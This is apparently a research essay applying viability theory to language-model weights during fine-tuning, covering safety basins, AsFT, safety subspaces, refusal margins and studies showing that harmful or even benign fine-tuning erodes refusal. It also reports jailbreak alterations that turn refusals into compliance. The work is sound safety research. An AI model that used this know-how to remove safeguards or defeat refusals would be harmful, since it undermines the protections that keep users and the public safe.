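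The training data are a control if the person trying to keep the model safe chooses them, and a disturbance if someone else does. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) defines three ranges for such a disturbance: an adversary may alter up to n training examples by a bounded amount, remove up to n, or replace up to n with anything. The limit applies to the whole dataset, so an adversary who makes all n changes in the early batches can make none later. In a viability analysis, the state therefore has to include how many changes the adversary has left. Otherwise the worst case allows n changes at every step.

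### Why stopping makes every safe model viable

If the trainer may stop at any time, one possible trajectory from any safe θ is to stop immediately and leave the parameters unchanged forever. Every state in K is therefore in the viability kernel, so Viab(K) = K. The discrete-time algorithm for the kernel would remove nothing in its first round and finish. Knowing whether a model is in the plain kernel is thus the same as knowing whether it is safe now.

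The car approaching a wall cannot stop instantly, but fine-tuning can. Even if the optimiser uses momentum, that momentum is only a set of stored numbers, and θ stops changing once the trainer ends the run.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) encounter the same problem in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. They call an update rule safe if the updated model meets its specification whatever dataset the rule receives. They point out that a rule that never changes the model is trivially safe if the model already met the specification. Marín and Chaudhary (2026) rely on a similar fact in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*. Their Agent Viability Framework concerns the behaviour of AI agents in operation, and its kernel is non-empty because the controller can always choose STOP.

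The stopping argument is no longer enough if the model must learn something before training stops, if updates are compulsory, or if someone else controls the training.

### Learning a task without leaving the safe set

A developer fine-tunes a model to teach it a new task. Let C be the set of parameter settings at which the model performs that task well enough, for example with 60% accuracy on arithmetic problems. The developer needs a trajectory that reaches C without leaving K, and can stop training once it gets there. The starting models from which such a trajectory exists form the viable-capture basin of C.

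The target C should lie inside the safe set K, as *Viability kernel computation* (Mullier, Chapoutot and Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2016) assumes. Otherwise the model could leave K just as it masters the task. If only the finished model has to be safe, the relevant set is the ordinary capture basin of C ∩ K, which may be larger because the trajectory can pass through unsafe settings on the way.

Experiments by Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the answer depends heavily on the task. They fine-tuned an aligned version of Qwen-3.5-4B on 1,000 examples, half from the task and half harmful requests with harmful answers. The tasks included SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The harm figures below are the percentages of 700 harmful test prompts for which a classifier judged the model's answer harmful.

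| Model | SST-2 accuracy | Harm after SST-2 | GSM8K accuracy | Harm after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, before fine-tuning | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% | 35.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 97.3% | 54.6% | 63.3% | 63.7% |
| SafeLoRA | 95.2% | 36.3% | 13.5% | 35.8% |
| Method of Entesari and Fazlyab | 95.7% | 34.0% | 26.7% | 36.0% |

On SST-2, their method learned the task about as well as ordinary fine-tuning did, without added harm. On GSM8K, no method they tested came near 60% accuracy while keeping harm near its starting level. The aligned model could still be inside the viable-capture basin, because the basin depends on every permitted control, not just the few methods they tried. For instance, a developer allowed to drop the harmful half of the data would have more options.

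### Updates that cannot stop

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that in critical uses such as medicine and driving, safe deployment requires regular updates, because inputs change, people discover new vulnerabilities and regulators change their requirements. Where updates are required, keeping the current model unchanged is not a permitted control. A model is then in the kernel only if some sequence of acceptable updates can continue from it indefinitely.

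This is a stronger requirement than reaching one target safely. A model might stay in K while learning this month's task but end up at a point from which next month's update must take it out of K.

The constraint set K may also change. In Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' version for repeated updates, each new model must still meet the specifications for all earlier tasks, so K tends to shrink as tasks accumulate. Whether a model is viable then depends on time as well as on θ.

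### Data that someone else chooses

In a fine-tuning service, customers supply data and the provider runs the training. The provider can set the learning rate and mix in safety examples, while the customers' data act as a disturbance. The relevant set is the guaranteed kernel, or the discriminating kernel if the provider sees each dataset before choosing the settings.

However, if a provider can measure safety correctly and may discard any bad result and return the original model, its guaranteed kernel is all of K, as in the trivial case. The guaranteed kernel is informative only if the provider has to deliver a model that has learned from the customer's data.

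After publishing a model's weights, the original developer has no control over further training, and later trainers decide when to stop. The guaranteed kernel is then the invariance kernel, the set of models from which every permitted training trajectory stays safe. If every dataset is permitted, this set is probably empty, since someone can train the model directly on harmful answers. A useful guarantee has to assume a narrower range of data, such as benign data, and it covers only trainers who stay within that range.

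Widening the range of disturbances can shrink the guaranteed kernel but never enlarge it. Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara (2017), in *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model*, measured this effect for a dengue outbreak in Cali, Colombia. They looked for starting conditions from which daily insecticide spraying could keep infections below a cap for 60 days, however the infection rates varied within a given range. They compared fixed rates with two ranges, one wider than the other, and found that the kernel for fixed rates was highly sensitive to variation in those rates. A guaranteed kernel for fine-tuning would likewise depend on how much damage the analyst assumed other people's data could do.

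### A margin that training reduces and repair restores

A simple example with invented numbers shows how these kernels differ. Suppose a model has a safety margin h between 0 and 10. Each fine-tuning round first reduces the margin by d, which is between 1 and 4. The developer then repairs the model, for example with further safety training, which restores up to r but cannot raise the margin above 10. The margin must never fall below 0, even before the repair.

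If the developer chooses the data, the best choice is the mildest, d = 1. With r = 3, the kernel is then h ≥ 1. A model that starts at 1 falls to 0, recovers to 3 and stays above 0 after that, while a model that starts at 0.5 falls below 0 in the first round.

Now suppose customers choose the data, and the worst they can do is d = 4. With r still at 3, the model can lose 1 in every round even after full repair. Starting from 10, it can begin the eighth round at 3 and fall to −1 during that round. The guaranteed kernel is empty because no starting margin is high enough. With r = 4, the kernel is h ≥ 4. A model at 4 falls to 0 and recovers to 4, and can repeat this forever.

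| Who chooses the data | Loss d to plan for | Maximum repair r | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 3 | h ≥ 1 |
| Customers | 4 | 3 | Empty |
| Customers | 4 | 4 | h ≥ 4 |

In general, the kernel is the set h ≥ d if r ≥ d, and is empty otherwise. A model with a margin of 5 and r = 3 is therefore viable if the developer picks the data but has no guarantee of viability if customers do, even though its present safety is the same in both cases.

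The backward iteration gives the same results. For d = 4 and r = 3, the models that can survive one round have h ≥ 4, those that can survive two have h ≥ 5, and those that can survive n have h ≥ n + 3. After seven rounds only h = 10 remains, and after eight nothing does. Each of these sets contains the kernel. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) points out that one can also approximate the kernel from inside, since the kernel contains every viable set. With d = 4 and r = 4, for example, a model at 10 falls to 6 and recovers to 10, so we know the kernel is not empty without having to find the rest of it.

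When a state is outside the kernel, Alvarez and colleagues suggest relaxing the constraints, allowing stronger controls or changing the dynamics. Relaxing the constraint does little good here, because the model starting at 10 would last only five rounds longer if the developer allowed the margin to fall to −5. Increasing the repair from 3 to 4 solves the problem, as does limiting the customers' data so that d is at most 3, which gives the kernel h ≥ 3.

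The result also depends on when the constraint applies. If nobody uses the model until the repair is complete, only the margin after repair has to be non-negative. Then, with d = 4 and r = 4, every h ≥ 0 is in the kernel. With r = 3 the kernel is still empty, but the model starting at 10 doesn't violate the constraint until the eleventh round.

The example assumes that the margin determines what can happen next. In a real model the state is θ, and two models with the same margin may lose different amounts of it when trained on the same data. A developer who measured only h could not tell which was closer to the boundary of the kernel.

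### Discrete steps

A proof that gradient flow stays in K does not show that training stays in K, because training takes discrete steps that can jump over the boundary. For the loss ½Sx² with S = 15, the flow never leaves the set x ≥ 0, but gradient descent with η = 0.1 goes from 1 to −0.5 in its first step. Showing that training stays in K requires checking where each step lands or bounding how far it can land from the flow.

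Entesari and Fazlyab derive their method from a condition on gradient flow, and note that the guarantee also requires exact values of the constraint and its gradient. With mini-batches, sampling error can move the model out of the safe set. They suggest adding a buffer by targeting a stricter constraint than the one the model must satisfy. This reduces violations but does not rule them out.

### Noise and stochastic viability

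A guaranteed kernel covers the worst case, which can be far too pessimistic for sampling noise. If the training code samples examples independently, it could in principle draw the most damaging mini-batch at every step. Doyen and De Lara's alternative is the stochastic viability kernel at confidence level β, the set of states from which some control policy satisfies the constraints throughout a finite horizon with probability at least β. The policy can respond to the state at each step.

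They compute it backwards. If the constraints and dynamics do not change with time, let Vₙ(x) be the highest achievable probability of staying in K for another n steps. V₀(x) is 1 if x is in K and 0 otherwise. For x in K,

Vₙ₊₁(x) = max over u of E[Vₙ(f(x, u, w))],

and outside K the value is zero. The kernel for n steps contains the states with Vₙ(x) ≥ β. The formula assumes that the disturbances at different steps are independent. Training code that shuffles the data and uses each example once per pass violates this assumption, unless the state also includes the examples still to come.

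In the margin example, suppose r = 3 and each round independently has d = 4 with probability 10% and d = 1 otherwise. The kernels over ten rounds, with full repair each time, are as follows.

| Required probability of staying safe | Kernel |
|---|---|
| 80% | h ≥ 1 |
| 95% | h ≥ 4 |
| 99% | h ≥ 5 |
| 100% | Empty |

A model at 4, for example, leaves K if the first two rounds are both bad, which has a 1% probability. Longer unlucky sequences raise its total probability of leaving slightly above 1%, so it is just outside the 99% kernel. The 100% kernel is the guaranteed kernel for ten rounds, which is empty because even a model at 10 cannot stay in K through eight bad rounds in a row.

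A high probability that one model stays safe can still be too low for a whole family of models. The IBM model has 146 derivatives on Hugging Face. If that many people each fine-tuned the same model, and each result independently had a 99% chance of staying safe, the chance that all 146 stayed safe would be only 23%.

### Infinite horizons

The standard viability kernel requires safety forever, which may be stricter than necessary. In the random version of the margin example, eight bad rounds in a row will eventually happen, so the probability of staying in K forever is zero whatever the starting margin. But a model that starts with a margin of 10 stays in K for about a hundred million rounds on average.

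The same problem can arise without randomness. With d = 4 in every round and r = 3.99, the kernel is empty, yet a model starting at 10 stays safe for 601 rounds. For a product that will have perhaps twenty updates, it doesn't matter that the kernel is empty, and the exit time is more useful.

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use a finite horizon because their noise is unbounded, which rules out guarantees over an infinite horizon. They require the system to stay safe until time T with probability at least 1 − δ. For a single fine-tuning run, T could be the number of optimiser steps. For a published model, T would also have to cover later fine-tuning runs, and the original developer may not know how many there will be.

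### Existing work

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have computed a viability kernel over the weights of a language model under fine-tuning. The idea of applying viability theory to neural networks dates back to at least 1996, when Aubin published *Neural Networks and Qualitative Physics: a Viability Approach*, a book listed in the bibliography of *Retro-Prospective Differential Inclusions and their Control by the Differential Connection Tensors* (2013). *A Framework for Provably Stable and Consistent Training of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2023) applies a theorem from viability theory to a network's weights during training. According to the theorem, if a trajectory stays in a closed set and converges, its limit is an equilibrium. The weights can therefore converge only where the expected gradient of the loss is zero, but this does not establish that the model is safe there.

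Researchers in reinforcement learning work with viability kernels over the states of an environment. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues study agents that avoid states with few safe actions left, and Eisele and colleagues train a simulated walker to avoid failure. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns the sets of states from which an agent can stay safe for one step, two steps and so on. These sets shrink towards the kernel. In all three, the state describes the agent's surroundings or body, and the constraint does not apply to the weights that training changes.

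Other work applies related control methods to language models while they generate text. *BarrierSteer* (2026) steers a model's internal activations towards a learned safe set without changing its parameters. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier* (2026) also controls generation rather than training.

Sosnin and colleagues treat training as a dynamical system and compute a region that contains every parameter setting training could reach if someone changed the data within a stated range. Their calculation runs forwards from one starting model, whereas computing a viability kernel requires an answer for every starting model. The forward calculation could be enough for a developer publishing a single model, because if the region lies inside K at every step, the model is safe against all those changes. The exact region is intractable for all but the simplest models,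 so they compute a larger region that contains it. If the larger region extends outside K, the model may still be safe. Their analysis also fixes the order of the data, the starting parameters and settings such as the learning rate, but someone who fine-tunes the model later could choose a different order or learning rate.

Wang, Wang and Ban (2024), in *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, study how far the whole set of minima of the loss moves when the training data change. For fully connected networks, they prove a bound on this movement proportional to the change in the data. The bound applies to where training could end, so a trajectory might still leave K on the way. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify a locally invariant domain, a connected region of parameter space in which every point meets the specification, and keep all updates inside it, so they don't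 need to analyze trajectories.

The method of Entesari and Fazlyab is the closest match to the problem in this section. It defines a safe set in a language model's parameter space and modifies each update to keep the model inside. An update of zero satisfies their condition at any point in the set, so by the stopping argument the safe set is its own viability kernel, and computing the kernel would give no new information. It is still unknown which tasks a given model can learn without leaving the set, which is the question of its viable-capture basin.

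## The safe set of a language model

Two inequalities, D ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, define the safe set K for the braking car. For a language model, K lies in the space of the model's parameters, which has billions of dimensions. To test whether a point is in K, researchers have to load the model with those parameters, prompt it and judge its answers. They therefore know K only from samples, mostly taken along a few straight lines through an aligned model's parameters.

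### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, introduced the safety basin, a region of parameter space around an aligned model in which measured safety stays high. They start from the aligned parameters θ, choose a random direction d̂ and measure

f(α) = S(θ + αd̂),

where S is the attack success rate. They rescale the direction in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, so α = 0.1 changes every layer by 10% of its norm. S comes from 80 requests in AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and a program counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a typical refusal phrase.

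In all four chat models tested, each with seven or eight billion parameters, the attack success rate stayed near its original level for small α and then jumped almost like a step function. Scores on three school and university subjects changed gradually. A 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter version. The edge may be less abrupt than it looks, because 20 steps between α = −0.5 and 0.5 are too coarse to show how a change unfolds within less than 5% of a layer's norm.

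Some models beyond the edge produce gibberish rather than harmful answers. At α = −0.25 along one direction, Llama-2-7B-chat fluently offered guidelines for creating computer viruses. At α = 0.25 it still refused, and at ±0.5 it produced gibberish. A program that looks for refusal phrases counts gibberish as a successful attack, whereas the harmful compliance rate of Cao and colleagues counts only compliance with the harmful request. The broken models far from θ are therefore outside K under the first measure but inside it under the second.

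To compare models, Peng and colleagues average the remaining safety over the sampled points:

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], with α uniform on (−a, a) and S(α) < S_max.

The VISAGE scores use S_max = 100 and a = 0.5, and are averaged over three random directions. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 73.3. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, their attack success rates on 520 requests were 85.2% and 89.2%, respectively. The model with the higher score had the lower attack success rate, which fits the claim that VISAGE predicts fragility, but the comparison covers only two models, and both lost most of their refusals.

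The condition S(α) < S_max excludes the points where every attack succeeds, so if the attack success rate were 0 inside a basin and 100 outside, VISAGE would be 100 whether the basin ended at α = 0.05 or at α = 0.4. Peng and colleagues therefore describe the score as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure. Width matters more for viability because it limits how far a trajectory can go before it leaves K.

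*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses VISAGE to track models through benign fine-tuning. Training on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions and answers, lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's VISAGE score from 78.5 to 57.0 and raised its attack success rate from 2.1% to 12.7%. Training moved the model to a point where more of the surrounding parameter settings are unsafe. The paper describes this as basins becoming narrower, but K is a fixed set of parameter settings and does not change during training.

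Bach and colleagues also define the basin as the part of K connected to the aligned model. This matters because a continuous trajectory cannot reach a separate part of K without leaving K on the way. K may well have separate parts, since it contains an enormous number of copies of any safe model and the settings between two copies need not be safe. These copies exist because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves a network's answers unchanged.

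### Random directions and training directions

Measuring K along random directions can make it look much larger than it is in the directions that affect safety. Suppose safety depended on a single direction v, and K were the slab of points within a distance w of the aligned model along v. A random unit vector in n dimensions has a component of only about 1/√n along v, so a straight line from the aligned model in that direction would stay in K for a distance of about w√n. With eight billion parameters, K would look about 90,000 times wider along a random line than along v.

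In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) establish with 99% confidence that adding noise of standard deviation 0.01 to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B leaves its AdvBench score unchanged in more than 90% of random directions. They then search for the most damaging perturbation of the same length. Along that direction, every capability they measure has collapsed by the smallest distance they test, so they find no basin.

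Fine-tuning directions fall in between. When the developer of Qwen2.5-7B trained it further on data like the original, the weights moved in a direction that behaved like a random one. One epoch on Alpaca led in a direction where the basin was narrower and its edge sharper, even though the dataset is harmless. Ten steps on harmful examples led in a direction where safety collapsed quickly while mathematics and coding ability survived.

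Chen and colleagues find basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge too, although Peng and colleagues believed that only safety had them. They also find that the abrupt edge appears mainly when each answer scores either 0 or 1. The landscape is smooth when they measure the probability of the right answer instead. They argue that 0-or-1 scoring is not the whole explanation, because inside a basin the model's sentences often change while its final answers stay correct.

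The size of a basin does yield a guarantee that covers every direction. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to all the weights, and let p be the expected safety score, between 0 and 1, of the noisy model. If fine-tuning then moves the parameters by a total distance r, the expected score of the noisy fine-tuned model is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues establish p ≥ 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The bound is then above 0.5 only for r below 0.0038. The noise itself moves seven billion weights by a total distance of about 250, some 65,000 times as far. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose, but robustness to random noise cannot by itself justify a larger radius, because the bound is exact when the safe set is a half-space.

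### The narrow basin of AsFT

If K is much wider in some directions than in others, a trainer would like to know which. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, propose an answer that needs no safety data. Many developers publish both an aligned model and the base model it came from. The alignment direction is the difference between them:

d = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned.

Fine-tuning the aligned model on harmful examples gives a harmful direction, and the experiment measures how far the model can move in each direction before it becomes unsafe.

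| Model | Tolerated distance along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this shape a narrow safety basin. They also report that the harmful direction is nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006. This is weak evidence that the alignment direction is special, because almost any two unrelated directions in billions of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The tolerated distances are better evidence, though they compare the alignment direction with one chosen for being harmful.

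Their training method, also called AsFT, splits each update ΔW into a part along the alignment direction and a part C⊥ΔW orthogonal to it, and penalises the orthogonal part:

L = L_task + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖².

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The harm figures are percentages of unsafe answers to new malicious instructions.

| Task | Harm, ordinary fine-tuning | Harm, AsFT | Task score, ordinary | Task score, AsFT |
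|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 48.0 | 6.0 | 94.5 | 93.3 |
| AG News (news topics) | 17.6 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 56.0 | 14.4 | 23.8 | 26.0 |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 20.4 | 3.2 | 49.8 | 58.9 |

Any λ from 0.1 to 10 worked, but accuracy fell at higher values. When the AG News data contained no harmful examples, harm was 2.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6% with AsFT, so this test shows little about benign fine-tuning.

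AsFT clearly reduces harm, but why it does so is less certain. If the alignment direction is a single direction in each weight matrix, nearly all of the update is orthogonal to it, so penalising the orthogonal part is almost the same as penalising total distance from the aligned model. Harm could then fall mainly because the model stays close to where it started. When Yang and colleagues penalised only movement along the alignment direction, harm stayed high, but this would happen under either explanation, because such a penalty restrains almost none of the update. The result for Lisa favours their explanation, since Lisa also limits drift but left harm at 16.8% on AG News. However, Lisa differs from AsFT in other ways.

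The penalty is also the same for a step along d as for a step against it. A full step against d leads back to the unaligned base model, so K cannot contain the whole line.

### Subspaces and lists of weights

Some defences assume that safety occupies its own linear subspace of the weights, so that a trainer can protect it by projecting updates. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, test this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. They take the difference between an aligned model and its base model, and use a singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of it. They do the same for models they trained specifically on safe answers. These directions span the candidate safety subspace.

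They then fine-tune the models on useful data (mathematics problems), harmful data or a mixture, and project the resulting updates. Projection affected harm and usefulness in much the same way, which it would not do if the subspace were specific to safety. Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-3B on a mixture with 20% harmful examples raised its accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness score, on the scale from 1 to 5, from 1.47 to 1.99. Projecting the update onto three quarters of the directions gave 68% and 1.76, which kept 58% of the gain in accuracy and 56% of the increase in harm.

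A different subspace might still be specific to safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compare the updates directly. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be matrices whose orthonormal columns span the leading directions of two updates, k₁ and k₂ in number. Their overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖²/min(k₁, k₂),

with the norm taken over all entries. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. If safety had its own subspace, a harmful update should overlap most with the alignment update, since the two change safety in opposite directions. In fact the harmful update overlapped most with the useful one. In the models trained specifically for safety, the largest overlap was between the useful and the safety updates. The models' internal activations gave a similar result: two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics problems.

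These experiments count against any defence that expects to remove harm, and little else, by deleting the leading directions of an alignment update. They are also in tension with the account in *AsFT*, because harmful updates remained effective after projection onto the alignment subspace. The two results are compatible if the benefit of AsFT comes from restraining the model during training. A penalty during training can lead the optimiser to another way of learning the task, which a later projection cannot do because it only discards part of what the model has learned.

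Another approach defines a safety region as the weights, neurons or layers on which refusal depends. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) test whether different datasets give the same list of components. They run each of four published methods on ten sets of harmful requests, producing ten lists per method, and divide the number of components on all ten lists by the number on at least one. This ratio is 1 when the lists are identical.

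| What the method selects | Overlap of ten lists | Overlap after removing components that matter for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual weights, by effect on the loss (SNIP) | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Individual weights, by effect on the output (Wanda) | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons (SafeNeuron) | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Weights in LoRA matrices (NLSR) | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

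For the remaining method, SafeLayer, which selects whole layers, Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published result.

The overlap across ten lists can be low even when the lists share most of their weights. Suppose each list has 1,000 weights, of which 700 are common to all ten and the other 300 appear on no other list. The union then has 3,700 weights, so the overlap is only 700/3,700, or about 0.19. The low values therefore do not rule out a common core, but they show that one dataset is not enough to find it.

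Results from varying the order of the datasets in the SafeNeuron comparison strengthen Li and colleagues' case. Nine of the ten datasets came from a single source. Adding one of these last reduced the remaining overlap by only 3.3%, which made the lists appear to converge. Adding the tenth dataset, from a different source, last reduced it by 23.7%. The apparent convergence came from sampling the same source repeatedly. Li and colleagues describe their work as a test of consistency rather than a refutation of the defences, and it covers only moderate-sized models and mostly English data.

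Even if the list is correct, protecting what is on it might not be enough. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that harmful fine-tuning could remove refusal without changing the part of the model they had identified as restoring it. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports a related difficulty, with attacks succeeding in eight random subspaces through nearly orthogonal updates. Updates in many directions can take the model out of K, so blocking one direction leaves the others open.

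### A safe set without a safe subspace

None of this rules out the existence of K. Li and colleagues use "safety region" to mean a set of coordinates, the weights that matter for safety, whereas K is a set of points, the weight settings that are safe. Once someone has chosen h, K is the set of θ where h(θ) ≥ 0, whether or not any subspace or list of weights describes it.

Suppose a model has two parameters and its safety margin is h = 1 − θ₁θ₂. Starting from (0, 0), the model can move any distance along either axis and remain safe. The margin is 1 at both (3, 0) and (0, 3), but adding these two safe moves gives (3, 3), where the margin is −8. The safe moves therefore do not form a subspace, and neither parameter alone determines whether the model is safe, yet the safe set K has an exact definition and a smooth boundary. Products of parameters are common in neural networks because a signal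 passes through the weights of one layer and then those of the next.

The dangerous directions also depend on the model's current parameters. On the boundary of this K, the margin falls fastest in the direction (θ₂, θ₁). This direction is (1, 1) at the point (1, 1), but (0.25, 4) at the point (4, 0.25), where the margin is much more sensitive to θ₂ than to θ₁. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) derives safety-relevant directions from the Fisher information matrix, but the derivation holds only for small changes around one checkpoint. Springer and colleagues argue that methods to preserve alignment must track these directions as they change during training.

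Viability theory can handle a curved safe set K. Its theorems require K to be closed, but K need not be flat, convex or aligned with any coordinates, because the theorems use a separate tangent cone at each boundary point. In practice, a curved set in billions of dimensions is hard to work with because, unlike a subspace, it may have no description short enough for a computer to store.

Some evidence suggests that parts of the loss landscape keep their shape during fine-tuning. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) computed the loss of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a 20 × 20 grid of small parameter changes, before and after training on Dolly. The pattern of curvature differed by 1.46% for harmful content and by 20.37% for general instructions. They infer that fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour rather than erasing it. However, their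 measure ignores the level of the loss. If the loss on harmful answers fell by the same amount everywhere, the pattern of curvature would not change, but the model might start to comply with harmful requests.

### Choosing the safety margin

The simplest margin is a threshold minus the attack success rate, for example h = 5% − S(θ), but with this margin K may not be closed. Suppose a model always chooses its most likely opening word, and complies if refusal and compliance are exactly tied. A sequence of safe settings, where refusal is slightly more likely, can then converge to an unsafe one, where the two are tied. A continuous margin avoids this problem. One candidate is the lowest log-odds of refusal across the test prompts, which is positive only if the model is more likely than not to refuse each prompt.

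Any finite list of prompts gives a proxy for K that is too large, because a model belongs to the intended safe set only if it behaves safely on every relevant prompt, and leaving most of them out can only admit more models. Even if 80 test requests were a random sample of the harmful requests people make, a model that refused all of them could have a failure rate of up to 3.7% at 95% confidence. Test lists are not random samples, and small changes in wording can change whether a model refuses. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of altered harmful prompts, but for about a third of the original prompts, at least one alteration defeated the refusal. No alteration obtained executable malware, but for some text requests, such as ransom notes, more than 20% of refusals changed to compliance.

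The safe set K also depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests with both a refusal classifier and Llama-Guard, a model that labels answers safe or unsafe. The two disagreed on 9,653, or 10.6%. In 92% of these cases, the answer contained no recognisable refusal but Llama-Guard rated it safe. A model that answers harmful requests with warnings and harmless advice could therefore be outside K under the refusal classifier but inside it under Llama-Guard.

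K also depends on how the model is used. When Peng and colleagues removed the system prompt from one Mistral model, its VISAGE score fell from 74.1 to 20.8, although its weights were the same. A developer who publishes weights cannot ensure that later users keep the system prompt, so K should then require safety without it, which makes K smaller. If K also requires resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat refusal, the aligned model itself may fall outside K. Four of six jailbreaks worked on Llama-2-7B-chat, yet some versions with slightly perturbed weights resisted them much better.

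VISAGE takes surrounding points into account, so it may be a better margin than the attack success rate at a single point, but it requires many evaluations. Bach and colleagues (2026) point out that it is also not differentiable, so a training algorithm cannot follow its gradient. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) proposes a latent vulnerability score, which measures how much safety a model loses per unit of change to its internal activations. This score can reveal fragility in a model that passes every behavioural test. But it is near zero for a model that is already harmful, so it would need to be combined with a behavioural test to define K.

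### A smooth margin and an abrupt failure

A toy experiment from August 2026 illustrates why an internal margin can be more useful than observed behaviour. An independent author trained a small transformer on an ordinary task and a refusal behaviour, then fine-tuned it on an unrelated task. In three runs with different random seeds, refusal stopped at steps 210, 2,000 and 300, but the refusal margin (the gap between the model's raw scores for refusing and complying) declined smoothly in all three, with a half-life of roughly 40 to 150 steps.

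A smooth decline can produce such different failure times if the margin flattens out near the threshold. Suppose the margin starts at 10 and halves every 100 steps. It reaches 0.2 after 564 steps and 0.1 after 664, so noise of 0.1 can change the time of failure by a hundred steps or more. At the start, the margin falls by 0.1 in less than two steps. A trainer who watches only whether the model refuses won't learn that the margin is shrinking until the model fails.

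The experiment is very small, with one hand-built refusal behaviour, a toy network and three seeds. The author noticed the smooth decline only after seeing the results, though a preregistered test again found that internal erosion preceded failure in all three seeds. The margin also tracked the boundary of K imperfectly. It ended at 1.04, 0.81 and −6.43, so in two runs it was still positive after refusal had failed. In a control with a different vocabulary, it fell by about 36% while refusal survived in two of three runs. The ordinary task failed within 10 to 20 steps, but the monitoring system didn't raise an alarm until step 60, so such a margin gives useful warning only when the decline is slow enough.

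### Safety properties other than refusal

A model that refused every request would satisfy any margin that measured only refusal of harmful requests. K therefore needs a minimum standard for ordinary requests too, and usually margins for accuracy, privacy or whatever else the developer promises. The combined margin is the smallest of the separate ones, and an analyst must find the viability kernel for all the requirements at once.

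Honesty is harder to express as a margin. TruthfulQA, a common benchmark, consists of questions that many people answer wrongly. A model may answer them falsely out of ignorance rather than dishonesty, and answering them truthfully does not show that it would be honest when it had a reason to deceive. A margin for a model's goals would have to distinguish between models that give the same answers in every test but would act differently in other circumstances. There is no agreed test for this, so for now a viability analysis can include the behaviour that people expect good goals to produce, but not the goals.

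## What experiments on harmless fine-tuning data show

If the safe set K were invariant under ordinary fine-tuning, training a model on harmless data could never take it out of K. Researchers test this by measuring a model's safety before and after fine-tuning it on such data. In some experiments the model's safety barely changes, and in others the model stops refusing most harmful requests.

### The first measurements

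Qi and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat directly, for one epoch (a single pass through the data). They used Alpaca and Dolly, and they also connected the Llama model to an image encoder and fine-tuned it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images. The harmfulness rate below is the share of answers with the worst score, 5.

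| Model | Data | Harmfulness score before | After | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 1.29 | 2.47 | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 1.25 | 2.11 | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 1.05 | 1.79 | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 1.05 | 1.61 | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 1.05 | 1.95 | 0% | 18.8% |

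Whether these runs left K depends on the maximum harmfulness rate used to define it. With a limit of 10%, all five runs start inside K and end outside it. With a limit of 35%, none leaves. With a limit of 5%, GPT-3.5 Turbo with Alpaca's system prompt is outside K before any fine-tuning.

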